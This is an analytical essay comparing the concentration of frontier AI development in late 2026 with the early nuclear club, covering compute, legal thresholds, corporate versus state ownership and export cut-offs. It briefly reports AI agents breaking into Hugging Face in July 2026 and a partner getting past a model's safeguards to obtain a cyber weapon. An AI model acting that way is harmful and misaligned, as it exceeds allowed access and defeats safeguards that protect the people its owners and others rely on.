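# Concentration of Frontier AI Development Compared with the Early Nuclear Club

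## The comparison and the argument behind it

The early nuclear club consisted of the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon by the end of 1964. The United States tested first, in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. The Soviet Union followed on 29 August 1949, Britain on 3 October 1952, France on 13 February 1960 and China on 16 October 1964.

As of December 2026, a similarly small group of companies trains the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. These general-purpose systems write text and code, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability any model has reached at the time. A frontier developer is an organisation that trains such models itself rather than renting or adapting those of others.

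People who write about AI policy often compare frontier AI developers to the early nuclear club. They may mean only that both groups are small, or they may mean that both are small for the same reasons. The second claim implies that if scarcity of a physical ingredient kept the nuclear club small, scarcity of chips should also keep the number of frontier AI developers small.

### The leading AI developers

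Three American companies head the rankings. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranks models as of mid-November on a composite of tests in office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5. The order at the top depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology.

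Each company sells several versions. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two share a single underlying model. Fable has safeguards against misuse in biology and cyberattacks and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for Mythos. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the company's frontier model and Sol as the efficient one for everyday work. Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) introduced Google's Argon version in October, and Google had added Carbon and Neon versions by late November.

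Two more American companies could also be counted as frontier developers. On 12 October, Meta launched a family of models that it says can compete at the frontier, according to *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026). In July, *OpenAI, Meta and xAI unleash flurry of new AI models this week* (Euronews, 2026) named xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alongside OpenAI and Meta. That month, Artificial Analysis (2026) counted xAI's Grok 4.5 among the models that had just lowered the price of a given level of capability.

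The Chinese developers Moonshot (Kimi K3.1 Pro), DeepSeek (V4.1 Flash) and Z.ai (GLM-5.3) follow at some distance, though how far behind they are depends heavily on the measure. When Moonshot launched its model on 23 October, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, then the leader. Four days later Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the tests in the index, and Kimi's score became 46 while Claude's remained 58. The boundary of the AI group is therefore less clear than that of the nuclear club, which countries joined by exploding a test device.

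### What goes into a bomb and what goes into a model

Fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, sustains the chain reaction in a bomb. When a neutron splits an atom, the atom releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which split other atoms if enough of the material sits close together. Mined uranium must be enriched before it can be used in a bomb, because only about 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, the kind that sustains the reaction, and bomb makers usually want around 90 per cent. Enrichment raises the share by separating two kinds of uranium atom that behave alike in chemical reactions and differ in mass by little more than one per cent. Plutonium forms inside a reactor as uranium absorbs neutrons, and a chemical process called reprocessing then extracts it from the spent fuel.

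A large AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers in two main stages. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model predicts each token from those before it, and a program measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right token more likely next time. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks such as mathematical problems or programming jobs, and a person, another model or an automatic check scores the attempts. Further adjustments then make high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists both stages among the areas of research that went into that model.

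Both consume compute, which is the computing power that developers use to train, run or experiment with AI models. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the size of a training run is the total number of them. A common approximation for pretraining is

total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where two of the six operations go into the prediction and four into working out the correction. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text. The product is 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A single chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what a leading AI chip of 2023 achieved in practice, would need about 475 years for the job. Ten thousand such chips would finish in a little over 17 days. Whoever wants a large model within a reasonable time needs a great many chips at once, and this is the fact on which the comparison with fissile material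 rests.

Training a model produces a file of numbers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the files of their best models on computers they control and sell access to the models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, and anyone can then download, run and build on the model, according to *Open-weight models* by the research group Epoch AI. The three Chinese models named above are open-weight. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had reached earlier. On 3 December the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Ergo, a model from Amazon. Epoch AI, which has its own index, found an average lag of four months for the best open-weight models since January 2026. Nuclear weapons have no counterpart to open-weight models, since no member of the club ever made a finished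 bomb available for others to copy for free.

### Who compares AI with nuclear weapons, and to what end

Much of the public comparison between AI and nuclear technology is about danger. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), an essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes how quickly the comparison spread after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Within months, leading scientists signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested an AI version of the agency that regulates American nuclear plants.

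The academic literature is more varied. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, strategy or institutions, excluding those that mention the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory. The remaining 43 works fall into four problem areas. Some study the first years of a new technology, such as physicists' attempts in the 1930s and 1940s to keep fission research secret. Others borrow from Cold War strategy, and a third group looks to nuclear agencies and treaties as models for international agreements. The newest area is domestic safety rules, where the precedent is more often nuclear power plants than bombs.

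All four concern what governments and developers should do. Why so few actors have the technology is a side issue in this literature and comes up mainly in proposals to control who gets AI chips. Sastry and colleagues, whom Hatz discusses at some length, argued in 2024 that chips are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain, so governments can control them in ways they cannot control data and algorithms. Under O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" plan of the same year, named after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", participating states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and jointly restrict essential inputs to states that do not join.

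In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) go furthest in equating compute with fissile material. They want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium", and they argue that compute largely determines what a model can do, just as the quantity of fissile material influences the yield of a weapon. The parallel is imperfect, because a state with too little fissile material cannot produce a nuclear explosion at all, whereas a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute still gets a working model, though a weaker one. A shortage of compute may therefore leave a developer behind the leader without excluding it.

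Hatz records the usual objections to the analogy: nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy; private companies lead in AI, where states led in nuclear work; software is hard to detect and changes fast; and governments do not agree about the risks of AI as they did about the bomb after Hiroshima. She replies that the analogy can be useful without close similarity. It supplies concepts such as deterrence, draws attention to policies that failed, and makes ambitious proposals thinkable because statesmen once took similar ones seriously. This is a good defence of these uses, but it does not extend to a causal claim. The concept of deterrence can still be useful if uranium and chips behave differently, but a prediction that AI will stay in few hands because the bomb did requires the same mechanism in both cases. The nuclear record is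 also only one case, a limitation that Hatz notes from earlier work by Zaidi and Dafoe.

Klyman and Piliero are sceptical of the analogy, but they grant that both technologies depend on finite physical inputs, which they consider fortunate for anyone who hopes to control either one. Few states could enrich uranium or reprocess fuel on an industrial scale, and few actors have the compute to build advanced models. When the essay appeared, the United States and China together controlled more than two-thirds of the world's compute. Restrictions on chips can therefore limit who builds such models.

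They think the resemblance ends there. Reactors, centrifuges and scientists are easy to notice when they cross a border, while an openly released model cannot be recalled once it spreads. They also see a firm line between civil and military work in the nuclear field, but not in AI. That line is less firm than they suggest, since the same centrifuges can produce reactor fuel or bomb material, and France and Japan have reprocessed spent fuel for civil purposes.

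Their remaining objection is that AI is decentralised, because companies built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments built two. These figures show that private firms lead, but they give little indication of how many firms are at the frontier, because a notable model can fall well short of the best. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) argues more broadly that AI has far lower barriers to entry than nuclear technology, largely because of how cheaply models spread once developers release the weights. This spread is strong evidence about who can use AI, but weaker evidence about who can train the next frontier model.

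### The argument in five premises

Put as an argument, the claim that the AI group is small for the reasons that kept the nuclear club small, and will remain so, runs as follows:

1. Only a handful of actors have the capability.
2. They are few because entry needs a scarce and costly physical input.
3. Those who hold the input can withhold it.
4. Neither leaked knowledge nor cheaper methods get round the input.
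5. Outsiders stay out because they cannot enter, not because they choose to.

Therefore the group will stay small.

A short list of members establishes only the first premise. The second gives a cause for the small membership. The other three imply that this cause will last, because they rule out that newcomers can buy the input, can manage without it, or have simply not tried. Each premise can hold for one technology and fail for the other.

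The third, for example, describes two different situations. Members of the nuclear club produced their own fissile material and could refuse to supply it to others. Most AI developers buy or rent their chips, so chip manufacturers and the governments that license chip exports hold most of the power to refuse supply. A frontier developer may hold some of that power or be subject to it.

The fourth premise depends largely on what "the capability" means. Someone who steals a bomb design must still build a reactor to make the plutonium, whereas someone who copies a model's weights has the finished product and can run it on far fewer chips than its training took. The copy brings them hardly any closer to training a better model, however. Copying therefore removes the need for the input if the capability is using a strong model, but it may not if the capability is training frontier models, unless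 the copy also helps its owner train a successor. More efficient training methods raise a similar difficulty, because a method that lets a follower reach last year's level with half the chips may also let the leader move further ahead with the same number of chips as before.

Counting members can never test the fifth premise, because the count doesn't distinguish states that cannot build a bomb from states that have decided against one. The difference matters for the forecast. If outsiders lack the means, the group can grow only as fast as they acquire them. But if they have the means and have chosen not to join, the group could grow within a few years of a few governments or companies changing their minds, or it could stay small for decades if their reasons for declining endure.

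## What counts as having the bomb and what counts as being at the frontier

The first premise, that only a handful of actors have the capability, is easy to check for the early nuclear club, because a state belonged if it had set off a nuclear explosion by the end of 1964. A state that had done so remained a member however few or outdated its weapons were. The standard for frontier AI is relative. The best model changes every few months, so a developer that stops improving its models drops out of the group once others move ahead.

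Testing a bomb is a slightly stricter standard than having one. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested that design, because its engineers trusted the simple mechanism. But a test proves that a state can build a working bomb, and other states can detect the explosion.

### How outsiders can tell

The Soviet Union did not announce its first test. On 3 September 1949, five days after the explosion in Kazakhstan, an American weather aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on a paper filter. American and British aircraft collected more samples over the following days, and President Truman made the test public on 23 September.

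The dust also gave analysts the approximate date. Fission produces dozens of radioactive substances that decay at different, known rates. Molybdenum-99 loses half its atoms in 2.75 days and barium-140 in 12.75 days. If both form at the same moment, the ratio of molybdenum to barium after t days is

starting ratio × 2^(−t/2.75) ÷ 2^(−t/12.75).

After five and a half days, a quarter of the molybdenum and about three-quarters of the barium remain, so the ratio of molybdenum to barium has fallen to roughly a third of its starting value. An analyst can use the measured ratio to calculate t, the time since the explosion. A reactor makes the same substances, but over weeks or months, so different pairs of them would give different dates. The pairs in the 1949 samples consistently gave dates in the last days of August, which pointed to a single explosion. Some senior American officials still doubted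 the finding until other intelligence supported it, according to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point.

The same essay argues that governments will have no equivalent of the paper filter to detect superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans in every intellectual field. Ordinary frontier models already present this difficulty, because a developer can train a model and use it internally for months without any physical trace of its abilities reaching outsiders.

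Outsiders can estimate the compute instead. *My picture of the present in AI* does so for Anthropic's Mythos. About 300 megawatts of electricity can run 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together perform about 4 × 10²⁰ low-precision operations a second. Three months at 40 per cent of that speed give 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The speed of the chips is public, but the number of chips, the length of the run and the rate of use are all guesses. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind the company's models, most of which used less than 10²⁶ FLOP this year, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Vladimir Nesov, replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that Mythos could still have used more, because McCandlish said only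 "most". The estimate may therefore be right or ten times too high, and even a correct figure would be weak evidence of how well the model performs.

Developers could report a more direct measure, pretraining loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that came next. A lower loss means that the model predicts text better. Researchers often convert loss to perplexity, which is e raised to the loss. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, and that no company cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing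 the frontier*.

Such limits would give AI fixed markers somewhat like a nuclear test. However, loss covers only pretraining, and two models with the same loss can differ greatly after reinforcement learning. Measuring loss also requires access to the model, and Kaplan notes that companies rarely share such data.

### Britain in 1952 and Meta in 2026

In 1952 Britain exploded its first device inside a ship off Western Australia. The Royal Air Force received its first atomic bombs in November 1953, but its first squadron of Valiants, the bombers that could carry them, did not form until 1955. For more than two years after the test, Britain belonged to the nuclear club with hardly any means of using a bomb. A definition that required a usable weapon would also exclude China at the end of 1964. China had set off its first device on a tower and did not drop a bomb from an aircraft until May 1965.

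The hydrogen bomb was a second threshold. It uses a fission explosion to compress and ignite fusion fuel in a separate stage. The first American test of one released about 500 times as much energy as the 1945 test in New Mexico.

| State | First nuclear test | First test of a two-stage hydrogen bomb | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 July 1945 | 1 November 1952 | 7.3 |
| Soviet Union | 29 August 1949 | 22 November 1955 | 6.2 |
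| Britain | 3 October 1952 | 8 November 1957 | 5.1 |
| France | 13 February 1960 | 24 August 1968 | 8.5 |
| China | 16 October 1964 | 17 June 1967 | 2.7 |

China was the last of the five to test a fission bomb, but it tested a hydrogen bomb more than a year before France. Three of the five had crossed this second threshold by the end of 1964. The Soviet date could be earlier under a looser definition, since a single-stage bomb the Soviet Union tested in August 1953 drew part of its energy from fusion. The second threshold was nevertheless as fixed as the first. France was already a nuclear power when it achieved in 1968 what the United States had achieved in 1952.

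Whether Meta is at the frontier is harder to settle. In October 2026 it claimed a place there with a model called Muse Wonder. *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026), an analyst's newsletter, called this Meta's first model at the frontier alongside those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Yet *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had listed Meta's Llama 3.3 among the frontier models of March 2025. Meta therefore either joined the group in October 2026 or returned to it after dropping out. Some of the evidence for its present standing also comes from Meta itself, which claims that Muse Wonder leads on memory and on long tasks.

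Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one of the leading models of November 2025, scored about 154 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds from many different tests. A company that reached 154 today would have a model as useful as Gemini 3 Pro was then, but it would not be at the frontier. A state that built an exact copy of the 1945 bomb in 1965, however, would have become a nuclear power.

How soon an idle developer drops out of the frontier depends on how fast the others improve. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the faster growth starting in April 2024. If membership means being within m points of the leader, and the leader's score rises by g points a year, that margin lasts an idle developer m/g years. With g up by 90 per cent, a margin that once lasted a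 year lasts a little over six months.

### Whether the value of AI rises in steps

One explanation for these differences is that the two technologies are valuable in different ways. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, describes the strategic value of nuclear weapons as binary, because even the oldest and crudest bomb changes how other states must deal with its owner. It cites the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, which followed decades of concern that Iran might acquire a bomb. The commentary describes the value of AI as continuous, like that of engines or electricity. That value depends on how well the technology performs, so merely having some AI matters very little.

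Nuclear weapons continued to add strategic value after a country's first bomb, though the first added by far the most. At the end of 1964 the United States had roughly 30,000 warheads and China had carried out one test. All five nuclear powers went on to build hydrogen bombs and large arsenals, which they would not have done if the first bomb had brought all the strategic value.

The best reply is that gradual improvement in AI can have sudden effects. An attacker whose model is slightly better than the defender's at finding software flaws may find the one flaw the defender missed, and then the break-in succeeds completely. The AI Frontiers commentary concedes that superintelligence could have a binary effect if it gave its creator a lasting advantage, but considers the concept ambiguous and unproven. The Modern War Institute essay also takes the possibility seriously, citing a comparison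 of a country that alone has superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But it gives a reason for doubt, taken from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. Technologies with broad uses have taken years or decades to spread through economies, and a country's ability to absorb them has often mattered more than its ability to invent them.

The reply succeeds for particular tasks, such as breaking into a given system, but it does not yet give the frontier as a whole a fixed boundary, because followers reach most new capabilities within months. That could change if AI sped up AI research so much that the leader's advantage grew by itself. Until then, the boundary of the frontier group is a convention that people choose for a purpose, as lawmakers have had to do explicitly.

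### Where the law draws the line

Laws most often define frontier models by training compute, according to *What are frontier AI models* by Third Way, a Washington think tank. The European Union's AI Act applies extra duties to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model has this status if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes when its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

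California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, including those for any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer and must publish a basic report when releasing it. Stricter requirements, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

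Both laws are meant to cover a group of models that changes over time. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the category covers the most advanced models "at that point in time", and the California legislature wanted its law to keep up with the frontier without burdening smaller companies behind it. Both laws still use a fixed number, because a company has to know its duties before it spends money on training. If a law covered models within six months of the best, a company's obligations would depend on rivals' unreleased models, about which it knows little.

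Developers can calculate a model's training compute in advance. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion parameters crosses the European threshold in pretraining at about 17 trillion tokens and the Californian one at about 167 trillion. From January 2027, a state department in California must review the state's definitions every year and favour ones that are simple, that developers can apply before training starts and that outsiders can verify.

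A fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two ways. As compute becomes cheaper, more models exceed it, including many far behind the leaders. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Better methods also reduce the compute needed to train capable models, so some can stay below the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) warned of this effect before either law took effect, and called compute an imperfect proxy for risk.

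McCandlish argues that this has now happened. According to IT之家, he says that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP alone can miss highly capable models, and that because the rules relied on it, they did not cover the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported the California law. Since June it has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish adds that regulators should also consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

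David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is far too low. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he puts leading models at around 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times higher, and warns that compliance costs would burden small developers and favour rich ones. Anthropic's disclosure weakens his objection to the number, since several models that advanced the frontier used less than a tenth of his figure. His concern about small developers is more serious, but a revenue test like California's would address much of it.

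No single number will stay right for long, and Bommasani and colleagues recommended that lawmakers be ready to replace both the measure and its value. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) goes partly in this direction. It recommends baseline standards for all AI companies and a power to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors, a criterion based on what a model does rather than how much compute went into it.

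### How many members there are in late 2026

The count depends heavily on the definition. The figures below are numbers of companies, though states might be the better unit.

| Definition | Who qualifies | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Has the best model | Anthropic or OpenAI, depending on the test | 1 |
| Within about six months of the best | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Moonshot, Amazon; possibly xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai | 6 to 9 |
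| Above the legal compute line of 10²⁶ FLOP | Probably Anthropic, OpenAI and Google; possibly Meta and xAI | about 3 to 5 |
| Able to train any large model from scratch | All of the above and at least eight others | about 17 |

The second row depends on the cut-off. By Raschka's measurements, Amazon was just inside the six-month limit, so a five-month limit would exclude it. Meta qualifies because of its October model. The evidence for xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai is thinner, but none of them is likely to be far outside the limit.

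The compute row is the least certain, because most companies keep their figures secret. It also measures willingness to spend as much as ability. At the rate in the Mythos estimate, 300 megawatts of chips would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about a week and 10²⁵ in under a day. With the European line, the count could therefore be anywhere from five to seventeen. A 10²⁶ threshold could also exclude an efficient company with one of the best models and include a wasteful one with a mediocre model.

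The widest definition can start from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies for managing severe risks from such models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. Adding the Chinese developers Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai makes seventeen. One or two of the twelve may not belong, because a company can publish a safety policy without having trained a large model from scratch. The list also leaves out developers that never published a policy.

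The nuclear count at the end of 1964 depends much less on the definition. Five states had tested a bomb, four had one they could deliver, and three had tested a hydrogen bomb. The count would exceed five only if it included states that could build a bomb but had not, which is the definition closest to the last row of the table.

"A handful" is thus a fair description of the AI group under the first three definitions but not the fourth. The later premises have to refer to the same group as the first. Evidence that the best models need enormous compute does not show that only a few companies can train a large model, since about seventeen can. A new company that trains a respectable model from scratch shows that the frontier has opened up only if its model comes close to the best.

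## Counting states and counting companies

The nuclear club was made up of states, while frontier AI developers are companies, several of them in the same country, so the size of the AI group depends on whether one counts companies or states. Of the six to nine companies within about six months of the best model, five or six are American and one to three are Chinese. Counted by state, the group has two members, fewer than the nuclear club had at the end of 1964.

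Three members of the early nuclear club, Britain, France and Russia, have no frontier developer. Britain comes closest, because the AI company DeepMind started in London, but Google's parent company Alphabet owns it. In *Programmable Sovereignty*, García-Herrero and Dutta (2026) use the term "N−2 problem" for the dependence of all but two of the world's N states on the United States, China or both.

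Both counts are useful because the number of companies affects prices and the pace of improvement, and the number of states determines how many governments can cut off everyone else's access.

### Who owned the American bomb programme

Private companies did much of the work on the first atomic bombs. DuPont built and ran the reactors and chemical plants that produced plutonium at Hanford, Washington. Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman each ran one of the uranium enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The University of California managed the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs.

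The government owned the plants, the uranium and plutonium, and the weapons. DuPont worked for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. When it left Hanford in 1946, General Electric took over the same reactors. DuPont knew as much about making plutonium as any organisation in the world, but it owned no reactors or uranium, so it could not have become a supplier.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put this arrangement into law. It gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all fissile material in the country and barred patents on atomic weapons. Congress did not allow private ownership until August 1964, two months before China's first nuclear test.

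Frontier AI has almost the opposite structure. Companies own the chips, the data centres and the weights, although one company rarely owns all three. Hyperscalers, the few companies with very large fleets of data centres, rent computing power to developers that may also compete with them. For example, Anthropic uses a huge Amazon cluster in Indiana, and Leicht writes in *The Moonshot* that xAI now rents computing power to Anthropic as well.

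| | American bomb programme in the late 1940s | American frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | The government owned all fissile material | Companies buy chips or design their own |
| Plants | The government owned them and contractors ran them | Hyperscalers and developers own or rent data centres |
| Finished product | The government owned the weapons | Developers own the weights |
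| Customers | One government | Anyone the developer accepts, unless the government objects |

The funding also comes from different sources. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, puts American federal spending on non-defence AI research at about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. Private investment in AI in the United States reached about $286 billion in 2025, according to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). That is almost ninety times as much, though private investment pays for much more than research. China's frontier developers are also companies, but Segal argues that the Communist Party sets their long-term direction more than Washington does for American developers.

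### Rivals under one government

In 1952 the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, partly to speed up work on the hydrogen bomb. Livermore and Los Alamos competed to design new warheads, and some scientists moved between them. But both laboratories worked for the same customer, which set their budgets. Neither could win business by charging less, and a physicist who left could not raise money and start a third laboratory.

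AI researchers can move between competing companies. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and in 2025 Meta hired researchers from several competitors with very large pay offers. Researchers who move take their knowledge of what works with them, which makes it hard for any company to keep a lead based on methods alone.

Prices have also fallen quickly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or about threefold a year. More efficient methods and better chips explain part of the fall, but without competitors a developer could have kept more of the savings as profit. So far, having only a small group of companies has not meant high prices.

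Rivalry among these companies gives much less protection against the government they share. In late September 2026, the White House asked the largest developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to stop giving their models to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). The companies did not object, and Anthropic restricted the institute's access to its new Mythos 5.1. Washington reversed the decision in October. One government can therefore restrict most of the leading AI companies with a request, whereas five governments would have had to agree to a common rule for the whole nuclear club.

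### Protection from an ally and access from a supplier

Most American allies never built a bomb and relied instead on an American promise to defend them. Under the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, members treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all, and the United States made clear that its response could be nuclear. It began stationing nuclear weapons in Europe in 1954 and had about 7,000 there by the late 1960s.

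The allies did not control these weapons. American troops kept custody of the warheads, even those that allied aircraft would carry. Britain hosted 60 American Thor missiles until 1963, and launching one required a British and an American officer to turn separate keys. From 1962 the United States added coded locks to many of its weapons in Europe.

Paid access to an American AI model leaves the user with even less, since the supplier keeps the weights and no treaty obliges it to continue providing access.

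The June 2026 cut-off showed how quickly access can end. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that on 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and, Fortune (2026) reported, even Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone. Less than two weeks earlier, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026), it had announced that governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries would get Mythos.

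Rozenshtein explains the probable legal basis. American export rules cover technology as well as goods, and giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as an export to that person's home country. The department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China but had never enforced export controls on access to an AI model. It is doubtful that remote use of a model counts as an export, because foreign customers' use of American online software generally had not been treated as one.

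David Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had got past Fable's safeguards and obtained something that worked as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the partner had found only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and which other public models could also find.

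Washington soon relaxed the order. Woodward and Rogoyski report that on 26 June it exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. Foreign customers regained access to Fable on 1 July, after 19 days without it, with tighter safeguards. Switching to a competitor was only a partial solution, because OpenAI's newest model would also be unavailable abroad at first, as AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reported on 26 June.

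Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that an administrative order can cut off any model a state reaches over the internet, without notice and usually without compensation. They answer the objection that June was an aberration by arguing that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works. The September request about Britain's institute supports this argument. But Washington reversed both restrictions within weeks, and American companies have a strong interest in their foreign revenue. The evidence so far points to short interruptions that allies cannot predict. A lasting exclusion remains possible but has not happened.

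A nuclear guarantee and access to an AI model are unreliable in different ways. In 1961 Charles de Gaulle, the French president, asked President Kennedy whether the United States would be ready to trade New York for Paris. Only a war could settle the question, so an ally could doubt the guarantee for decades while it still deterred attackers. A business that relies on an AI model for its daily work notices within minutes when the model becomes unavailable.

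### What states without a frontier developer have built

Many governments have responded by paying for their own AI. CNAS, a Washington think tank, counted 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries by the middle of 2026, up from one in January 2023 (*Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View*, 2026). Most of the new ones provide computing power. Governments that back a model often adapt a foreign open-weight one, most commonly Meta's Llama. About 40 per cent of the model projects train from scratch, and all of these models are far behind the frontier.

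**France** has Europe's best-known independent developer, Mistral. The company borrowed $830 million from seven banks for a data centre outside Paris with 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and 44 megawatts of capacity, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). It aims to have 200 megawatts of capacity across Europe by the end of 2027.

A rough calculation shows what the Paris site could do. Each chip can perform about 5 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. If Mistral used all of them at 40 per cent of that speed, it would need

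10²⁶ ÷ (13,800 × 5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 3.6 million seconds,

or six weeks, to reach the Californian threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of Anthropic's models this year used less than that. The size of a single training run therefore does not explain why Mistral is behind. But a developer also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers, and here the gap is enormous. Woodward and Rogoyski put the number of chips at Colossus 2, xAI's site in Tennessee, at about 550,000, or 40 times as many.

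Mistral has nonetheless found users. Its models tie with Google's Gemma as the second most common foundation for other countries' national models, after Llama.

**The United Arab Emirates** has spent much more. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, cites a reported $148 billion in AI investment at home and abroad since the start of 2024. The country has produced several open-weight models, including Falcon, Jais and K2 Think, and has agreed with the United States on a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus. It first tried to work with both American and Chinese companies, but after Washington restricted exports to it in 2023, it reduced its Chinese ties and brought its security standards closer to American ones.

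Joshi concludes that this exchanged reliance on Beijing for reliance on Washington. The Emirates gained bargaining power and steadier access to American technology, which may make the exchange worthwhile, but they did not gain a frontier developer, even though $148 billion would pay for many training runs. Much of the money went abroad, and the chips and much of the expertise remain American.

Switzerland set a more modest goal. A public consortium trained a model called Apertus from scratch on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. Apertus is well below the frontier, but the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents and got better results than with one of Meta's Llama models. That is a success for a government that wants to keep its documents within the country, and it did not require matching the leading developers.

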